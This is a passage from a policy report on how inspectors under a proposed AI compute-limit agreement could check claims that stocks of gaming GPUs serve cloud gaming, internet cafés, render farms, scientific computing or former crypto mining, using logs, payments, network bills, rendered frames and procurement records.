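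That comes to about 150 servers per location. A company training one large model would put its cards in one building with fast links between them, so this layout supports Haima's account. In contrast, a company that keeps 20,000 cards at one remote site has to explain how it serves players elsewhere.

Some of Haima's servers are PC-type machines with separate graphics cards, but others use phone-type processors with built-in graphics. *行業概覽*, the prospectus's industry overview, describes mobile games as the main source of demand for this kind of service. A company can serve millions of phone-game customers without any RTX 4090s, so an inspector should ask for separate user figures for PC games.

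Haima puts its computing capacity at 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for the first ten months of 2025. If these are the 32-bit operations that games mostly use, the capacity matches that of about 57,000 RTX 4090s. The company acknowledges that its GPUs fall under US export controls. It relies on a license exception and keeps the records the exception requires. An inspector could ask to see those records.

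Haima leases most of its servers from data center operators, telecom companies and leasing firms, and keeps them in other companies' buildings. An inspector can therefore compare the records of the owner, the building operator and the user. The agreement would have to specify which of them declares the cards. Otherwise the same card might appear in three declarations or in none.

User numbers are a poor guide to how many cards such a company needs. Haima reports that its cloud gamers play for an average of 59 minutes a day. If all 26 million monthly users did so every day, more than a million people would be playing at any moment, so most must play only occasionally. Promotional figures are even less reliable. CCIDnet's *产业数字服务优秀案例*, a collection of company case studies, credits Haima with over 100 million users a month. Even the prospectus gives two figures for monthly users of the company's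 cloud desktops, more than 920,000 in the text and 315,597 in a table. The company may have counted in different ways or over different periods, but an inspector can't work out how many cards it needs by dividing any of these numbers by players per card.

The industry overview offers a better check on unknown companies because it ranks the five largest Chinese providers of cloud rendering for games in 2024. Haima came first with 17.9% of the market's revenue, and the five together had about 54%. The whole market was worth only 2.6 billion yuan, or about $360 million, so a company that claims a fleet as large as Haima's should have enough revenue for others in the industry to notice. An inspector shouldn't rely on the ranking alone, because it leaves out companies that render only their own games and comes from a consultancy that Haima paid 1 million yuan.

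### Internet cafés and the companies that could pool them

Internet cafés charge customers by the hour to play on their computers, and e-sports hotels put similar computers in guest rooms. China had about 77,000 of these cafés and hotels in 2023, according to the research in Haima's prospectus. Haima sells equipment to them and has an interest in showing a large market, but the figure gives a sense of scale. If we assume they averaged 50 gaming computers each, they would have nearly 4 million cards. Even if all the cards were as slow as the RTX 4060, they would amount to about 236,000 H100-equivalents.

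Inspectors can easily check a café's need on site by counting seats, since each seat takes one card and a small stock of spares covers failures. The count is useful even when a café is large enough to exceed the MIRI draft's memory threshold. A distributor with 30,000 cards in a warehouse, supposedly for cafés, is harder to judge. At 50 computers per café, those cards would equip 600 cafés, and the distributor should be able to name them and produce their orders. The cafés would also need 30,000 seats that lack cards or have old ones to replace.

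Some cafés no longer need a card at every seat. Since 2023 Haima has sold them complete systems in which a rack of GPU servers runs the games and each seat has only a simple terminal. These sales brought in 273 million yuan in the first ten months of 2025, nearly half of Haima's revenue. Haima puts the price of a PC with an RTX 4070 at 8,500 yuan, so the same money would buy about 32,000 of them. An inspector may therefore find server racks in a genuine café business, but the owner can't also use the seats those racks serve to explain a separate stock of cards for café PCs.

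Idle GPUs in many cafés could be pooled, which is the reason to look beyond individual cafés. The third-largest provider in the industry overview is an unnamed Hangzhou company, listed in Shenzhen, that works in e-sports, computing power and AI. This description fits Shunwang Technology, whose half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), gives the same city and stock exchange. Shunwang is best known for software that cafés use to manage their computers, which gives it an obvious way to combine their idle cards. *PPLabs eyes capital refresh as losses linger on heavy investments*, by Lee, reports that another Chinese company, PPLabs, is already building an AI computing network from GPUs in scattered locations. Its AI cloud business still had a gross margin of minus 10.7%.

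A pool of café computers would be poorly suited to training a large model. With 1-gigabit connections between cafés, computers training the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section would need more than two minutes after every step to exchange corrections. Inference, or running a finished model, is much easier to divide among cafés because the computers can answer separate requests without exchanging data. An inspector who finds AI software in a café network should therefore suspect inference before training, although methods that exchange less data would make training easier.

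### Testing a claim about 20,000 cards

Suppose, as an invented case, that a company holds 20,000 RTX 4090s and says it uses them to stream games. On its busiest evening 12,000 people play at once, and each has a card to themselves. With a 15% reserve, the surplus formula gives:

Cards needed: 12,000 × 1.15 = 13,800

Unexplained surplus: 20,000 − 13,800 = 6,200

The surplus is about 2,070 H100-equivalents. The inspector has to test the peak, the number of players per card and the reserve before relying on this figure.

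The number of players per card makes the largest difference. Zhang and colleagues measured eight popular games on an RTX 2060, a gaming card from 2019, mostly at the quality that streaming services offered. On average, *League of Legends* kept the card busy 27% of the time and *Dota 2* 38%. Only three of the eight games averaged more than 50%. An RTX 4090 is about 13 times as fast, so one *League of Legends* player would leave nearly all of its capacity unused.

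If the company could run two sessions on each card, it would need 6,900 cards, and the surplus would grow to 13,100. The company might answer that its customers play the newest games in 4K at high frame rates, which could well take a whole RTX 4090. Its session logs should then show those games and resolutions. The inspector can also ask for a demonstration on a few cards, with the usual mix of games, to see how many sessions fit before the frame rate drops. Average use isn't enough to work this out, because *PUBG* used 41% of the card on average but 95% at its peak, so two sessions could at times need more than the whole card.

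A 15% reserve is reasonable by Haima's standards. The company reports that it used 87.8% of its capacity in 2024, so it had 14% more capacity than it used. In the first ten months of 2025, after a large expansion, it had 29% more. Providers need spare capacity for sudden demand. GeForce Now had service problems when players rushed to its new tier, according to HotHardware's *GeForce Now Fixed After Overwhelming Demand For RTX 5080 Tier Causes Issues*. But a provider can also rent cards when demand surges. Haima books capacity with its suppliers in advance and can buy more from competitors in an emergency, so a company that owns a much larger reserve should explain why it doesn't rent instead.

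The inspector can work out what other records should show for the number of players. Suppose the company runs an average of 6,000 sessions at once over a day, half its peak.

| Record | What the claimed sessions imply | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs | 144,000 hours of play a day | 6,000 sessions on average |
| Active players | About 146,000 a day | 59 minutes each, as at Haima |
| Outgoing video at the peak | 240 gigabits per second | 20 megabits per second for each stream |
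| Customer payments | About 346,000 yuan a day | 2.4 yuan an hour, a typical price in Haima's prospectus |

The payments come to about 126 million yuan a year, or roughly $18 million. Haima's 2024 revenue gives a similar estimate. It earned 277 million yuan from subscriptions on capacity equal to about 33,000 RTX 4090s, again assuming 32-bit arithmetic, and at that rate 13,800 cards would earn about 117 million. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because Haima's fleet includes phone chips and prices vary. But a company with 13,800 cards that earned only 10 million yuan from its players would have a serious discrepancy to explain.

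An inspector checking payments would need to look at who is paying. Haima sells mainly to other companies, which offer the games in their own apps. Its largest customer, Migu Culture, provided 35.7% of its revenue in 2024, according to Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site. Migu is also a Haima shareholder. That isn't improper, but it means an inspector would want Migu's records of its own players as well as the invoices between the two companies. A service that sells directly to players should be able to show their subscriptions. GeForce Now, for example, charges $19.99 a month for its most expensive tier.

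Network bills are stronger evidence, because a streaming company has to pay to send video out of the building, while training sends most of its data between cards inside it. A company with 12,000 players and an outside connection of only 10 gigabits per second could give each player less than 1 megabit per second, which is far too little to show a fast game clearly. The bill doesn't show what the traffic contained, so the inspector should check that it went to many home and mobile connections and rose when people were playing. Zhang and colleagues found a strong daily rhythm in the number of players on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. If a streaming service's traffic stays level all night, the company should be able to show that it has customers in distant time zones or give another explanation.

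Inspectors could also check records of the games. GeForce Now lets players use games they already own on Steam, Epic or Ubisoft, according to Counterpoint Research, so those stores could confirm that people logged in from its servers. Haima's customers supply the official game files. In either arrangement, the company should have contracts with publishers, stores or game platforms, and the titles should match those in its session logs. A company that claims 12,000 players but has no such contracts is either pirating games or not streaming them.

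### Why a surplus of zero isn't enough

Suppose the company gives up the 6,200 surplus cards and keeps 13,800. Every remaining card now has a purpose on the busiest evening. With 6,000 sessions on average, however, 7,800 cards are still idle at a typical moment:

Idle time: 7,800 × 24 = 187,200 card-hours a day

Possible training: 187,200 × 3,600 × 33 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²² operations a day

Time for 10²⁴ operations: about 45 days

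The calculation uses a rate of 33 trillion useful operations per second for each card, which is 20% of its 16-bit peak. Running day and night, the 6,200 surplus cards would have provided only 148,800 card-hours a day, so removing them would have dealt with the smaller part of the inspector's problem.

The 45-day figure is optimistic because it leaves out interruptions and slow links. Only 1,800 cards are free at the evening peak, but many more are free before dawn, so the company would have to keep resizing its training job or stop it every evening. The cards may also be in several cities, with slow links between them. If they ran at only 1% of their maximum speed, as in the earlier example with a 10-gigabit network, 10²⁴ operations would take about two and a half years. Even at that rate, the company would take 90 days to reach the MIRI draft's lower limit for further training of existing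 models.

The company might reasonably explain that it switches its cards off at night, in which case its electricity use should fall, or that it rents them to someone else. Haima can sell spare capacity to competitors and other platforms, and its consultants describe such trading as an emerging practice in parts of the industry. If capacity is sold, an inspector would have to trace the computing time to the buyer, who may not own any cards.

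Haima reported utilization of between 77% and 90% from 2022 to 2025. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 cards serving players who followed Steam's daily usage pattern were busy only about 40% of the time. Haima may count a card as in use whenever a customer has reserved it, or it may fill the quiet hours with other work. If customers have only reserved the cards, many of them could be free for training while Haima records them as busy.

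### Training between frames

A card can also train a model while someone is playing a game on it. Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft Research showed this with PilotFish, which they built to cut the cost of cloud gaming by using wasted GPU time.

If a card finishes a frame in 7 milliseconds and the next is due after 16.7, it has nearly 10 milliseconds to spare. PilotFish uses this time to train models. It detects the end of each frame and calculates how much time is left. Training consists of many small blocks of calculation, most of which take less than a millisecond and vary little in length between repetitions. PilotFish measures the blocks beforehand and starts one only if it should finish before the next frame. If a block runs late, the software can stop it within 0.7 milliseconds and later resume training from a saved copy of the model.

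The tests used an RTX 2060, five games and four models. The games ran almost as smoothly as they did alone, and training used up to 85.1% of the GPU time the games left idle. The average was 79% for the three image-recognition models. It was only 39% for a small language model of an older type, because some of its blocks took 2.4 milliseconds and often didn't fit between frames.

If the 6,000 active sessions at the company with 13,800 cards left their cards idle 60% of the time, and PilotFish recovered 79% of that idle time, the company would gain another 68,000 card-hours a day. Adding these to the hours from cards that nobody was playing on would shorten the 45 days to about 33. Faster cards would leave longer gaps between frames, so the gain on RTX 4090s could be larger.

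This is very different from training a modern language model on thousands of gaming cards. The models in the test were small enough to share the RTX 2060's 6 GB of memory with a game, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model would need six RTX 4090s to itself. When many cards train one model together, they usually wait for the slowest at every step, so a complicated scene in one player's game could delay all of them. Zhang and colleagues included jobs spread over several cards in their simulation, where PilotFish roughly doubled the cards' busy time to 81%, but they assumed that training and games used separate networks. A streaming company has little need for a separate training network, so an inspector who finds one should ask what it is for.

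Haima's business shows that the same fleet can serve games and AI commercially. The company doesn't assign its GPU servers to particular services. One chip can work on several customers' tasks at once, and one task can run across several chips. Haima also operates RunningHub.ai, where users generate images, audio and video with AI, and it has installed a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on its cloud desktops. These AI services mostly run models that are already trained, and they earn little so far. RunningHub.ai brought in 4.5 million yuan in the first ten months of 2025, less than 1% of Haima's revenue.

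If such a company declared 10,000 cards for games and 2,000 for AI, the split might be accurate for only part of the day. Inspectors would do better to ask for card-hours by type of work, with idle hours listed separately.

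## Render farms, visual effects and scientific computing

Render farms and scientific clusters run jobs from a queue. A user submits work, a scheduler passes it to the next free card, and the job saves its results to a file. Because nobody is waiting at a screen, the owner can keep the cards busy day and night instead of holding some back for the evening peak. Inspectors can compare the finished files with the card-hours the owner says they took, which isn't possible with a streamed game.

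### How a farm renders a film

Rendering turns a 3D scene into a picture. The software traces rays of light through a model of the shapes, surfaces and light sources to work out the color of each pixel. A film shows 24 frames a second, so a 90-minute animated film has about 130,000 frames.

A render farm's scheduler sends each frame, or a short run of frames, to a different card. That card loads the scene, renders the frame independently of the other cards, and saves it. Some work, such as simulating smoke, has to run in order because each moment depends on the one before, but studios usually finish it before they render. A farm needs storage that can deliver scenes quickly, but it has little use for fast links between cards, so inspectors who found such links would need an explanation for them.

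Each card needs enough memory for the whole scene. In *RTX 5090 trong Thực Chiến*, the commercial farm Super Renders Farm published the logs of two RTX 5090s that ran whatever jobs its customers sent for 51 days in the spring of 2026. Among the 57 jobs with memory records, the median was 5.6 GB, and nine out of ten needed no more than 11.5 GB. The largest needed about 37 GB, which is more than an RTX 5090 has. A job that large has to run on ordinary processors or it fails.

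Big studios often have very large scenes, which is one reason to render on CPUs, since a host machine can hold hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Pixar gives each artist a GPU for interactive work but sends its final renders to a farm of server CPUs, according to AMD, which makes them. Other users choose workstation cards with more memory. NVIDIA's *Taiwanese Supercomputing Center Advances Real-Time Rendering from the Cloud* describes a public render farm in Taiwan that runs on Quadro RTX cards, an older workstation line. The effects studio Wylie Co. moved from CPUs to GPUs and became 24 times faster overall, according to NVIDIA's *Visual Effects Multiplier*. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and the footnote on the comparison refers to a Quadro RTX, so the figure is weak evidence on whether a studio needs GeForce cards.

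Smaller studios and freelancers are more likely customers for a GeForce farm, but even their jobs may run mostly on CPUs. GPU jobs made up only about a quarter of Super Renders Farm's renders over 90 days, so an inspector shouldn't assume that a farm's graphics cards produced all of its output.

### How large render farms are

Commercial farms tend to advertise the machines a customer can rent and say less about how many they own. iRender's *GPU Render Farm Service*, for example, offers servers with up to eight RTX 4090s or 5090s. The largest pools with published counts belong to thousands of separate owners.

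The best-known network that pays people to render on their own cards is the Render Network, which grew out of the US graphics company OTOY. An undated GamesBeat article, *Otoy’s RNDR harnesses 14,000 GPUs to render cloud-based graphics*, puts it at 14,000 GPUs. In January, BlockEden.xyz (2026), the blog of a blockchain services company, put it at 5,600 "GPU nodes" with a combined score of 2 million on OctaneBench, a rendering speed test. The two counts aren't directly comparable because a node can hold more than one card. The test score is a more useful measure of the network's size. An RTX 4090 scores about 1,300, so the whole network could render about as fast as 1,500 RTX 4090s.

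In April the network's members voted to add Salad, a company that rents out idle gaming PCs. Miles announced the result on the company's behalf in *RNP-023 Approved*, and BlockEden.xyz (2026) put the addition at 60,000 GPUs. That would make it by far the largest documented pool, but most of those cards are probably idle most of the time. Salad expects about $4.3 million in revenue from the arrangement in its first year, or $72 per GPU, which would pay for only 30 days of work at ten cents an hour.

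A company that says it renders on 10,000 RTX 4090s is claiming more than six times the speed of the entire Render Network at the start of 2026. The claim may be true, but a business of that size should have many customers who can confirm it.

### Testing a claim against finished frames

The number of cards that a rendering project needs is:

Cards needed = frames delivered × GPU-hours per frame ÷ hours available

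A hypothetical film of 130,000 frames, at 4 GPU-hours per frame, would take 520,000 GPU-hours to render. To finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the studio would need about 240 cards. A company with 10,000 cards would have to render about 42 such films at once to use them all.

This is too strict because studios render most shots several times before the director approves them and do much of the work just before the deadline. The table allows for both.

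| Assumption | Cards for one film | Films needed to occupy 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame rendered once, evenly over 90 days | 241 | 42 |
| Each frame rendered three times, evenly over 90 days | 722 | 14 |
| Three times, with half the work in the last 30 days | 1,083 | 9 |
| The same, but on cards 3.2 times as fast | 339 | 30 |

Nine films would still be very unlikely to share a deadline. In a year, 10,000 cards provide 87.6 million GPU-hours, enough for 56 of these films even if each frame is rendered three times, and a company with that much work could name the films.

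Most of the uncertainty is in the GPU-hours per frame. The median customer frame on Super Renders Farm's RTX 5090s took about 24 seconds, one six-hundredth of the 4 hours in the example. At that speed, a single card would take 36 days to render the whole film once. These were mostly small commercial jobs, and a feature film has far heavier scenes. Even so, an inspector can't accept the holder's average without checking it.

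Render time also depends on the card. On 38 scenes that customers had rendered on both generations, the RTX 5090 was a median of 3.2 times as fast as the farm's older cards (RTX 2080 and 3080 class). The gain ranged from 1.6 to 5.1 times, and part of it came from how the farm had set up the older machines. A company that applies hours per frame from old cards to new ones may overstate its need about threefold, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

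The best check is for the inspector to pick some delivered frames at random, have the farm render them again from the original scene files on one of its cards, and compare the times with the log. If frames logged at 4 hours finish in 20 minutes, the company needs only a twelfth of the cards it claims to need. A studio may refuse to show an unreleased film, so the inspector can choose frames from released ones. Failed jobs don't justify a large allowance of extra cards, since only 18 of about 4,900 tasks failed on two RTX 5090s.

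Electricity records also help an inspector estimate how many cards are running, but the estimate should use each card's measured power instead of its rated power. Super Renders Farm found that an RTX 5090 drew 360 to 375 watts while rendering, although Nvidia rates it at about 575. Ten thousand of them would use around 3.7 megawatts, and an inspector who divided that by the rated power would conclude that only about 6,400 cards could be running.

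Some render farms never see the images their customers produce. iRender, for example, describes its product as raw remote servers that customers control through a remote desktop and can use to run any software they install. Such a farm can show who rented a card and for how long, but only the customer would have any images. An inspector then has to go to the largest customers and test their claims. Invoices for rendering software would support a customer's account, but their absence proves little, because Blender is free and its Cycles renderer accounted for about 74% of the GPU jobs at Super Renders Farm.

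### Which sciences suit gaming cards

A scientist's choice of card depends largely on how many digits the calculation needs. Single precision stores each number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits, while double precision uses 64 bits and keeps about 16. The RTX 4090 is faster than an H100 in single precision, with a peak of about 83 trillion operations per second against 67 trillion. In double precision it peaks at only about 1.3 trillion, against at least 34 trillion for the H100, because Nvidia gives GeForce cards very few 64-bit circuits.

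Quantum chemistry can need the extra digits of double precision. A molecule's total energy might be 1,000 units, while a difference of 0.001 units decides how it reacts. Single precision keeps barely enough digits to detect that difference, and rounding errors over millions of steps would exceed it. Much structural engineering and some fluid dynamics have similar precision problems. Chinese buyers seem to choose their hardware accordingly. In April 2026, one university institute asked for at least 24 A100s, an older data center GPU, for structural and fluid simulations, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Matching their double-precision speed would take about 180 RTX 4090s. A laboratory that says it bought thousands of gaming cards for this type of work should explain why it chose them.

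Other fields get along well with fewer digits:

- **Molecular dynamics** simulates how the atoms of a protein or a drug move. The program calculates the forces between atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats this many millions of times. Single precision is enough for most of the forces, and researchers often run many separate simulations with one card each.
- **Lattice physics** calculates the behavior of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, on a four-dimensional grid. The programs do most of the arithmetic at low precision and correct the result now and then in double. Creating the grids takes closely linked machines, but a few gaming cards can analyze each stored grid.
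- **Radio astronomy** combines signals from many antennas into one sharp picture. The signals need only a few bits each, so the 64-bit weakness hardly matters.

An inspector can calculate a radio telescope's computing needs from what is visible from the road. The machine that combines the signals multiplies those from every pair of receivers, so its work grows with the square of the number of receivers. If each receiver records two polarizations, the work is about 16 × receivers² × bandwidth in operations per second. CHIME, a Canadian telescope, has 1,024 receivers and a bandwidth of 400 megahertz, which comes to 6.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. About ten RTX 4090s could do this at their peak 8-bit speed, or about 100 at a tenth of that speed. CHIME itself uses AMD server cards. Searching the results for pulsars and other signals takes additional computing, but an observatory of this size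 would struggle to explain 5,000 gaming cards.

Inspectors can check claims about molecular dynamics in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory says that 1,000 RTX 4090s ran simulations for a year, and that each card simulated half a microsecond of a protein's motion per day, a plausible rate for a system of about 90,000 atoms. Together, the cards would have simulated 0.18 seconds. Folding@home, which runs simulations on volunteers' computers around the world, produced about 0.1 seconds for its large 2020 study of coronavirus proteins. A laboratory that had simulated more than that should have the data on its disks and have published some well-known papers.

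### GeForce clusters in laboratories

The GeForce clusters that laboratories have described are mostly much smaller than that. Jefferson Lab, a US nuclear physics laboratory, has used 256 RTX 2080s for lattice physics, in 32 machines of eight cards. The University of Texas had 96 GTX 1080 Tis in Maverick2, which it set aside mainly for machine learning. The Jefferson Lab cluster has 8 GB of memory on each card and 2,048 GB in total, which would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 1,280 GB, while Maverick2's gaming cards total 1,056 GB and would fall below it. An ordinary physics cluster may therefore have to be declared, and the inspector should expect some stocks above the threshold to have an honest explanation.

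Job logs are the first record to ask for. A log normally records the user, the start and end of each job, and how many cards it used, so an inspector can calculate the total card-hours and the peak number of cards in use. It may not show much about what the cards were used for. For example, a laboratory at National Taiwan University keeps a live status page, CMLab (2026), for machines with RTX 3090s and 4090s. On April 11, one machine with six RTX 3090s had one card running at 99%, two idle with most of their memory full, and three free. The page listed every user's program as "python", a language used for AI and many other kinds of software. Staff at some large supercomputers also record which circuits a job uses, which gives an inspector more information about the type of calculation.

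The log should agree with documents that other people hold. Many computing centers award each project an allocation of card-hours based on a written proposal, and the inspector can compare the hours used with the hours awarded. Grant agencies know what equipment they paid for. Published papers usually describe the simulations and often the hardware. But papers appear a year or two after the work, and some projects fail without producing one, so a missing publication is weaker evidence than a missing allocation or grant.

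NumberFields@home's *Top computers* lists machines that volunteers have lent to a mathematics project at Arizona State University, with each machine's card, driver and credit for completed work. Some have an RTX 4090 or an RTX 5070 Ti. If someone says a large stock of GPUs works for such a project, the project's records should show credit for that work. The university can't use this work to explain its own cards, because volunteers' machines did it.

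### When the declared use is itself AI

Inspectors will find AI software in honest render farms. About 83% of the Cycles rendering jobs on Super Renders Farm's RTX 5090s used an AI denoiser, a small, already trained model that removes the grain that ray tracing leaves in an image. The share was about the same on the older cards. The farm only runs the denoiser (inference) and doesn't train it, so its use shouldn't worry inspectors.

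Render companies also sell AI services. By January 2026, AI inference took up 40% of the Render Network's computing capacity, according to BlockEden.xyz. The network had begun trials of AI work on RTX 4090s and 5090s, but some leading image and video models would not run on its members' gaming cards. Render Network Foundation's *RNP-021* (2025) therefore proposed adding data center hardware. A farm that says it needs thousands of GeForce cards for the newest video models should show that the models run on those cards.

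Training is the hardest case, because the company admits to doing what the agreement limits. The inspector then has to work out which training the agreement allows and how much computing that training takes.

For a film studio the amount is often small. Suppose a studio adapts an image model with 12 billion parameters to draw its characters, using 10,000 pictures that the model sees 100 times each. If a picture counts as about 4,000 tokens, the usual six operations per parameter and token give:

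Operations: 6 × 12 billion × 4 billion tokens = 2.9 × 10²⁰

That is 0.3% of the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model. Suppose the studio has set aside 500 RTX 5090s for this work for 90 days. At 20% of their 16-bit peak, the GPUs could perform 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which is over the limit. They would finish the job the studio described in less than four hours. Fifty failed attempts would increase the total to eight days, and the studio would still have to account for the other 82 days.

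Scientific models can be much larger. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model, on 32 of Google's own AI chips in about four weeks, using at most 2 × 10²² operations. About 1,000 RTX 4090s could match that in a week at 20% of their peak speed. EvolutionaryScale, a US company, reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein model it released in 2024. That is slightly above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ for a new model, although ESM3 can't hold a conversation or write software.

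The parties to an agreement would have to decide what to do about such models. A single limit for everything is the easiest to check, but it would have stopped ESM3. An exemption for biology or weather would let that research continue but would be harder to check. Protein models and language models can share the same basic design and do nearly the same arithmetic, so the inspector would need to examine the training data or test the saved model to tell them apart. Some protein models might also help someone design a toxin.

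Exempting individual projects would be more practical than exempting whole fields. Before starting a project, each laboratory would register the model, its type of data and a budget of computing operations. The inspector could convert the budget into card-hours, as in the studio example, and ask about the laboratory's remaining card-hours. A budget with no time limit would be hard to use, because the same cards can finish a small project early and start on something else.

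### What procurement records reveal

Public universities often have to announce what they buy, so an inspector can check some of their purchases before visiting. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million.

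The average of about $30,000 per chip suggests that most were data center GPUs, although some of the prices may include other equipment. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the same records, gives examples. A state telecommunications research academy awarded a contract for four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s, a version of the A100 made for China, and ten RTX 4090s to control a container terminal remotely, but it had not yet awarded the contract. The examples therefore include no completed purchase of gaming cards, and the 56 chips are not good evidence of a GeForce stockpile.

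There is some evidence of such purchases elsewhere. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026), from a company that tracks Chinese businesses, found contracts that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded between November 2025 and May 2026 for RTX 5090s as well as A100s and H100s. The summary doesn't include the number of cards. According to the summary, the records indicate demand for AI training, fine-tuning and inference as well as scientific computing, so a university contract is weak evidence that the cards are for physics.

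The details of a contract can be more informative than its stated purpose, which is often a single phrase. C4ADS lists a medical AI project at Peking University whose order included a Quantum-2 switch, Nvidia equipment for connecting many chips at high speed. A buyer who wants cards for separate simulations doesn't need one. Prices can also help inspectors test a stated purpose. Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an had paid about 441,000 yuan for each of two seven-month contracts for a server with eight H200s, a newer and faster relative of the H100. If the server was available around the clock, that is roughly 11 yuan per chip-hour, close to the 10 yuan another supplier listed for a similar chip. The university had therefore probably paid for all eight chips the whole time, and it should be able to account for about 40,000 chip-hours of AI work under each contract.

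Those chips were rented, so they would not appear in a count of what the university owns. The records contained little about where the servers were or how the suppliers had obtained the chips. A university could also rent most of its computing and still cite the same research to justify the cards it keeps on site. An inspector can prevent this by asking for rental contracts as well as purchase records.

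A tender shows only that someone wanted a chip. WireScreen also studied purchases by the Chinese military and found the A100 in 177 records, more than any other model, but some of the tenders had failed. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* notes that the records don't show whether the controlled chips arrived. A contract award is better evidence, particularly because, according to Reuters, Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can deliver before they name the winner.

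The records also cover only a very small part of the trade. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, over about half a year, and said that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Buyers had often included the chips in large contracts for many products. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a US research institute, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Private companies, which don't publish their contracts, bought most of the million gaming and workstation cards that the Financial Times counted in 2026. A search for restricted models would also miss the RTX 5080, which needs no US license. An inspector who finds no contracts therefore learns almost nothing about what is in the building, but if a university's public contracts show 40 cards and the inspector finds 400, the university needs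 to explain how it got the rest.

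## Former cryptocurrency mines

Some holders will say that their cards are left over from cryptocurrency mining. Miners bought gaming cards by the million until September 2022, when mining rewards ended for Ethereum, the main coin they mined. An inspector can check a game-streaming company's players or a render farm's finished frames, but an idle mine has no current output to measure. The inspector therefore has to find out whether the cards were ever used for mining and why the holder still has them.

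### How GPU mining worked

A cryptocurrency records its payments in a public ledger called a blockchain. On Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, miners competed to add each new block of payments. A miner's graphics card combined the block with a trial number and ran them through a hash function, which turns data into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the result fell below a target, the miner won the block and received new coins. Otherwise, the card tried another trial number. This method, known as proof of work, produced a winner about every 13 seconds.

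Ethereum's designers made the speed of mining depend on how fast a card could read its memory. For each attempt, a card had to read about 8 KB from random places in a data file, which had grown to roughly 5 GB by 2022. An RTX 3080, a gaming card from 2020, can read 760 GB per second, enough for about 93 million attempts (93 megahashes) per second. By 2022, miners had stopped using cards with only 4 GB of memory because the file no longer fitted.

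Bitcoin miners have used specialized chips for about a decade, and those chips can't train AI models. A company that says its gaming cards mine Bitcoin is therefore either mistaken or describing something else, such as mining other coins through a service that pays in Bitcoin.

Ethereum mining ended on September 15, 2022, when the network switched to proof of stake, in which computers whose owners have deposited coins take turns adding blocks. This switch is called the Merge.

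### How many cards were left over

Analysts estimate the number of cards from the speed of the whole network:

Cards = network hash rate ÷ hash rate per card

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* gives Ethereum's hash rate as about 900 terahashes per second just before the Merge. That equals the output of about 9.5 million RTX 3080s at 95 megahashes per second each. Many miners had slower cards, so the article's guess was closer to 20 million cards, which implies an average of 45 megahashes per second.

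The formula overstates the number of GPUs if other machines supplied some of the network's speed. BIT Mining, for example, mined Ethereum with specialized chips, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* If such chips supplied a tenth of the speed, an estimate of 20 million cards would fall to 18 million. The average speed per card affects the estimate more, and nobody measured it directly.

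Hashrate Index, a mining data service, valued the GPUs that mined Ethereum at $7.19 billion. For 20 million cards, that is about $360 each, a believable price for a mixture of old and new models. This doesn't independently confirm the 20 million figure, because Hashrate Index probably based its valuation on the same network speed.

Other coins could absorb only a small part of this equipment. Tom's Hardware found that the hash rate of Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of Ethereum, had doubled to 158 terahashes, so it had taken in about 9% of Ethereum's former total. Hashrate Index expected roughly 16% of the equipment to move to other coins. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* reported that Ethan Vera, an executive at the mining company Luxor, had predicted about 100 terahashes, or 11%. Luxor owns Hashrate Index, so both forecasts come from the same company.

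Vera also said that as many as 20% to 30% of miners had shut down. Many others had sold their cards before the change. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* describes miners dumping cards on the second-hand market, where many prices had halved since the start of 2022. No comparably useful figures exist for cards that were stored or scrapped. A warehouse full of old mining cards is therefore possible, but an inspector can't treat it as likely just because millions of cards lost their main use.

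### What is in a mining rig

A typical rig held six to twelve cards on an open metal frame. The host machine had a cheap processor, perhaps 4 or 8 GB of memory, and an ordinary network connection. Each card connected to the host through a cable with one data lane, compared with sixteen in a normal graphics slot. This was enough because the cards worked separately. Each card received a short description of the next block, made billions of attempts in its own memory, and sent back a few bytes when one succeeded.

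Training needs much more from the host machine. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 128 GB during training, so each copy needs at least 13 RTX 3080s with 10 GB each. If 10,000 of these cards ran at full speed, they would compute a step of 4 million tokens in about a third of a second. Each card would then need more than a second to send its share of the corrections through a single lane at 1 GB per second, which is a good speed for a mining rig. A gigabit network between the rigs would add minutes of waiting to every step, as in the internet café example.

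To train a large model at a useful speed, the owner would have to replace almost everything except the cards and their power supplies, including the motherboards, processors, host memory, storage, network cards and switches. An inspector who finds old mining cards in new servers with a fast network should ask who paid for the upgrade and what it was for.

Inference is much less demanding, and a mining rig can do it with few changes. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes 3.5 GB, so it fits on one RTX 3080. It loads through the single lane in a few seconds and can then process requests from the card's own memory.

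### What miners turned into

CoreWeave, now a large US provider of computing for AI, started as an Ethereum miner with one GPU in 2016. Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud* describes how an acquaintance asked the company to run inference for someone's text adventure game because the large cloud companies charged too much. CoreWeave began renting out GPUs well before the Merge. By November 2021 it was mining with capacity its cloud customers left unused, according to CoinDesk (2021), so the same cards could earn money from mining and from AI on the same day.

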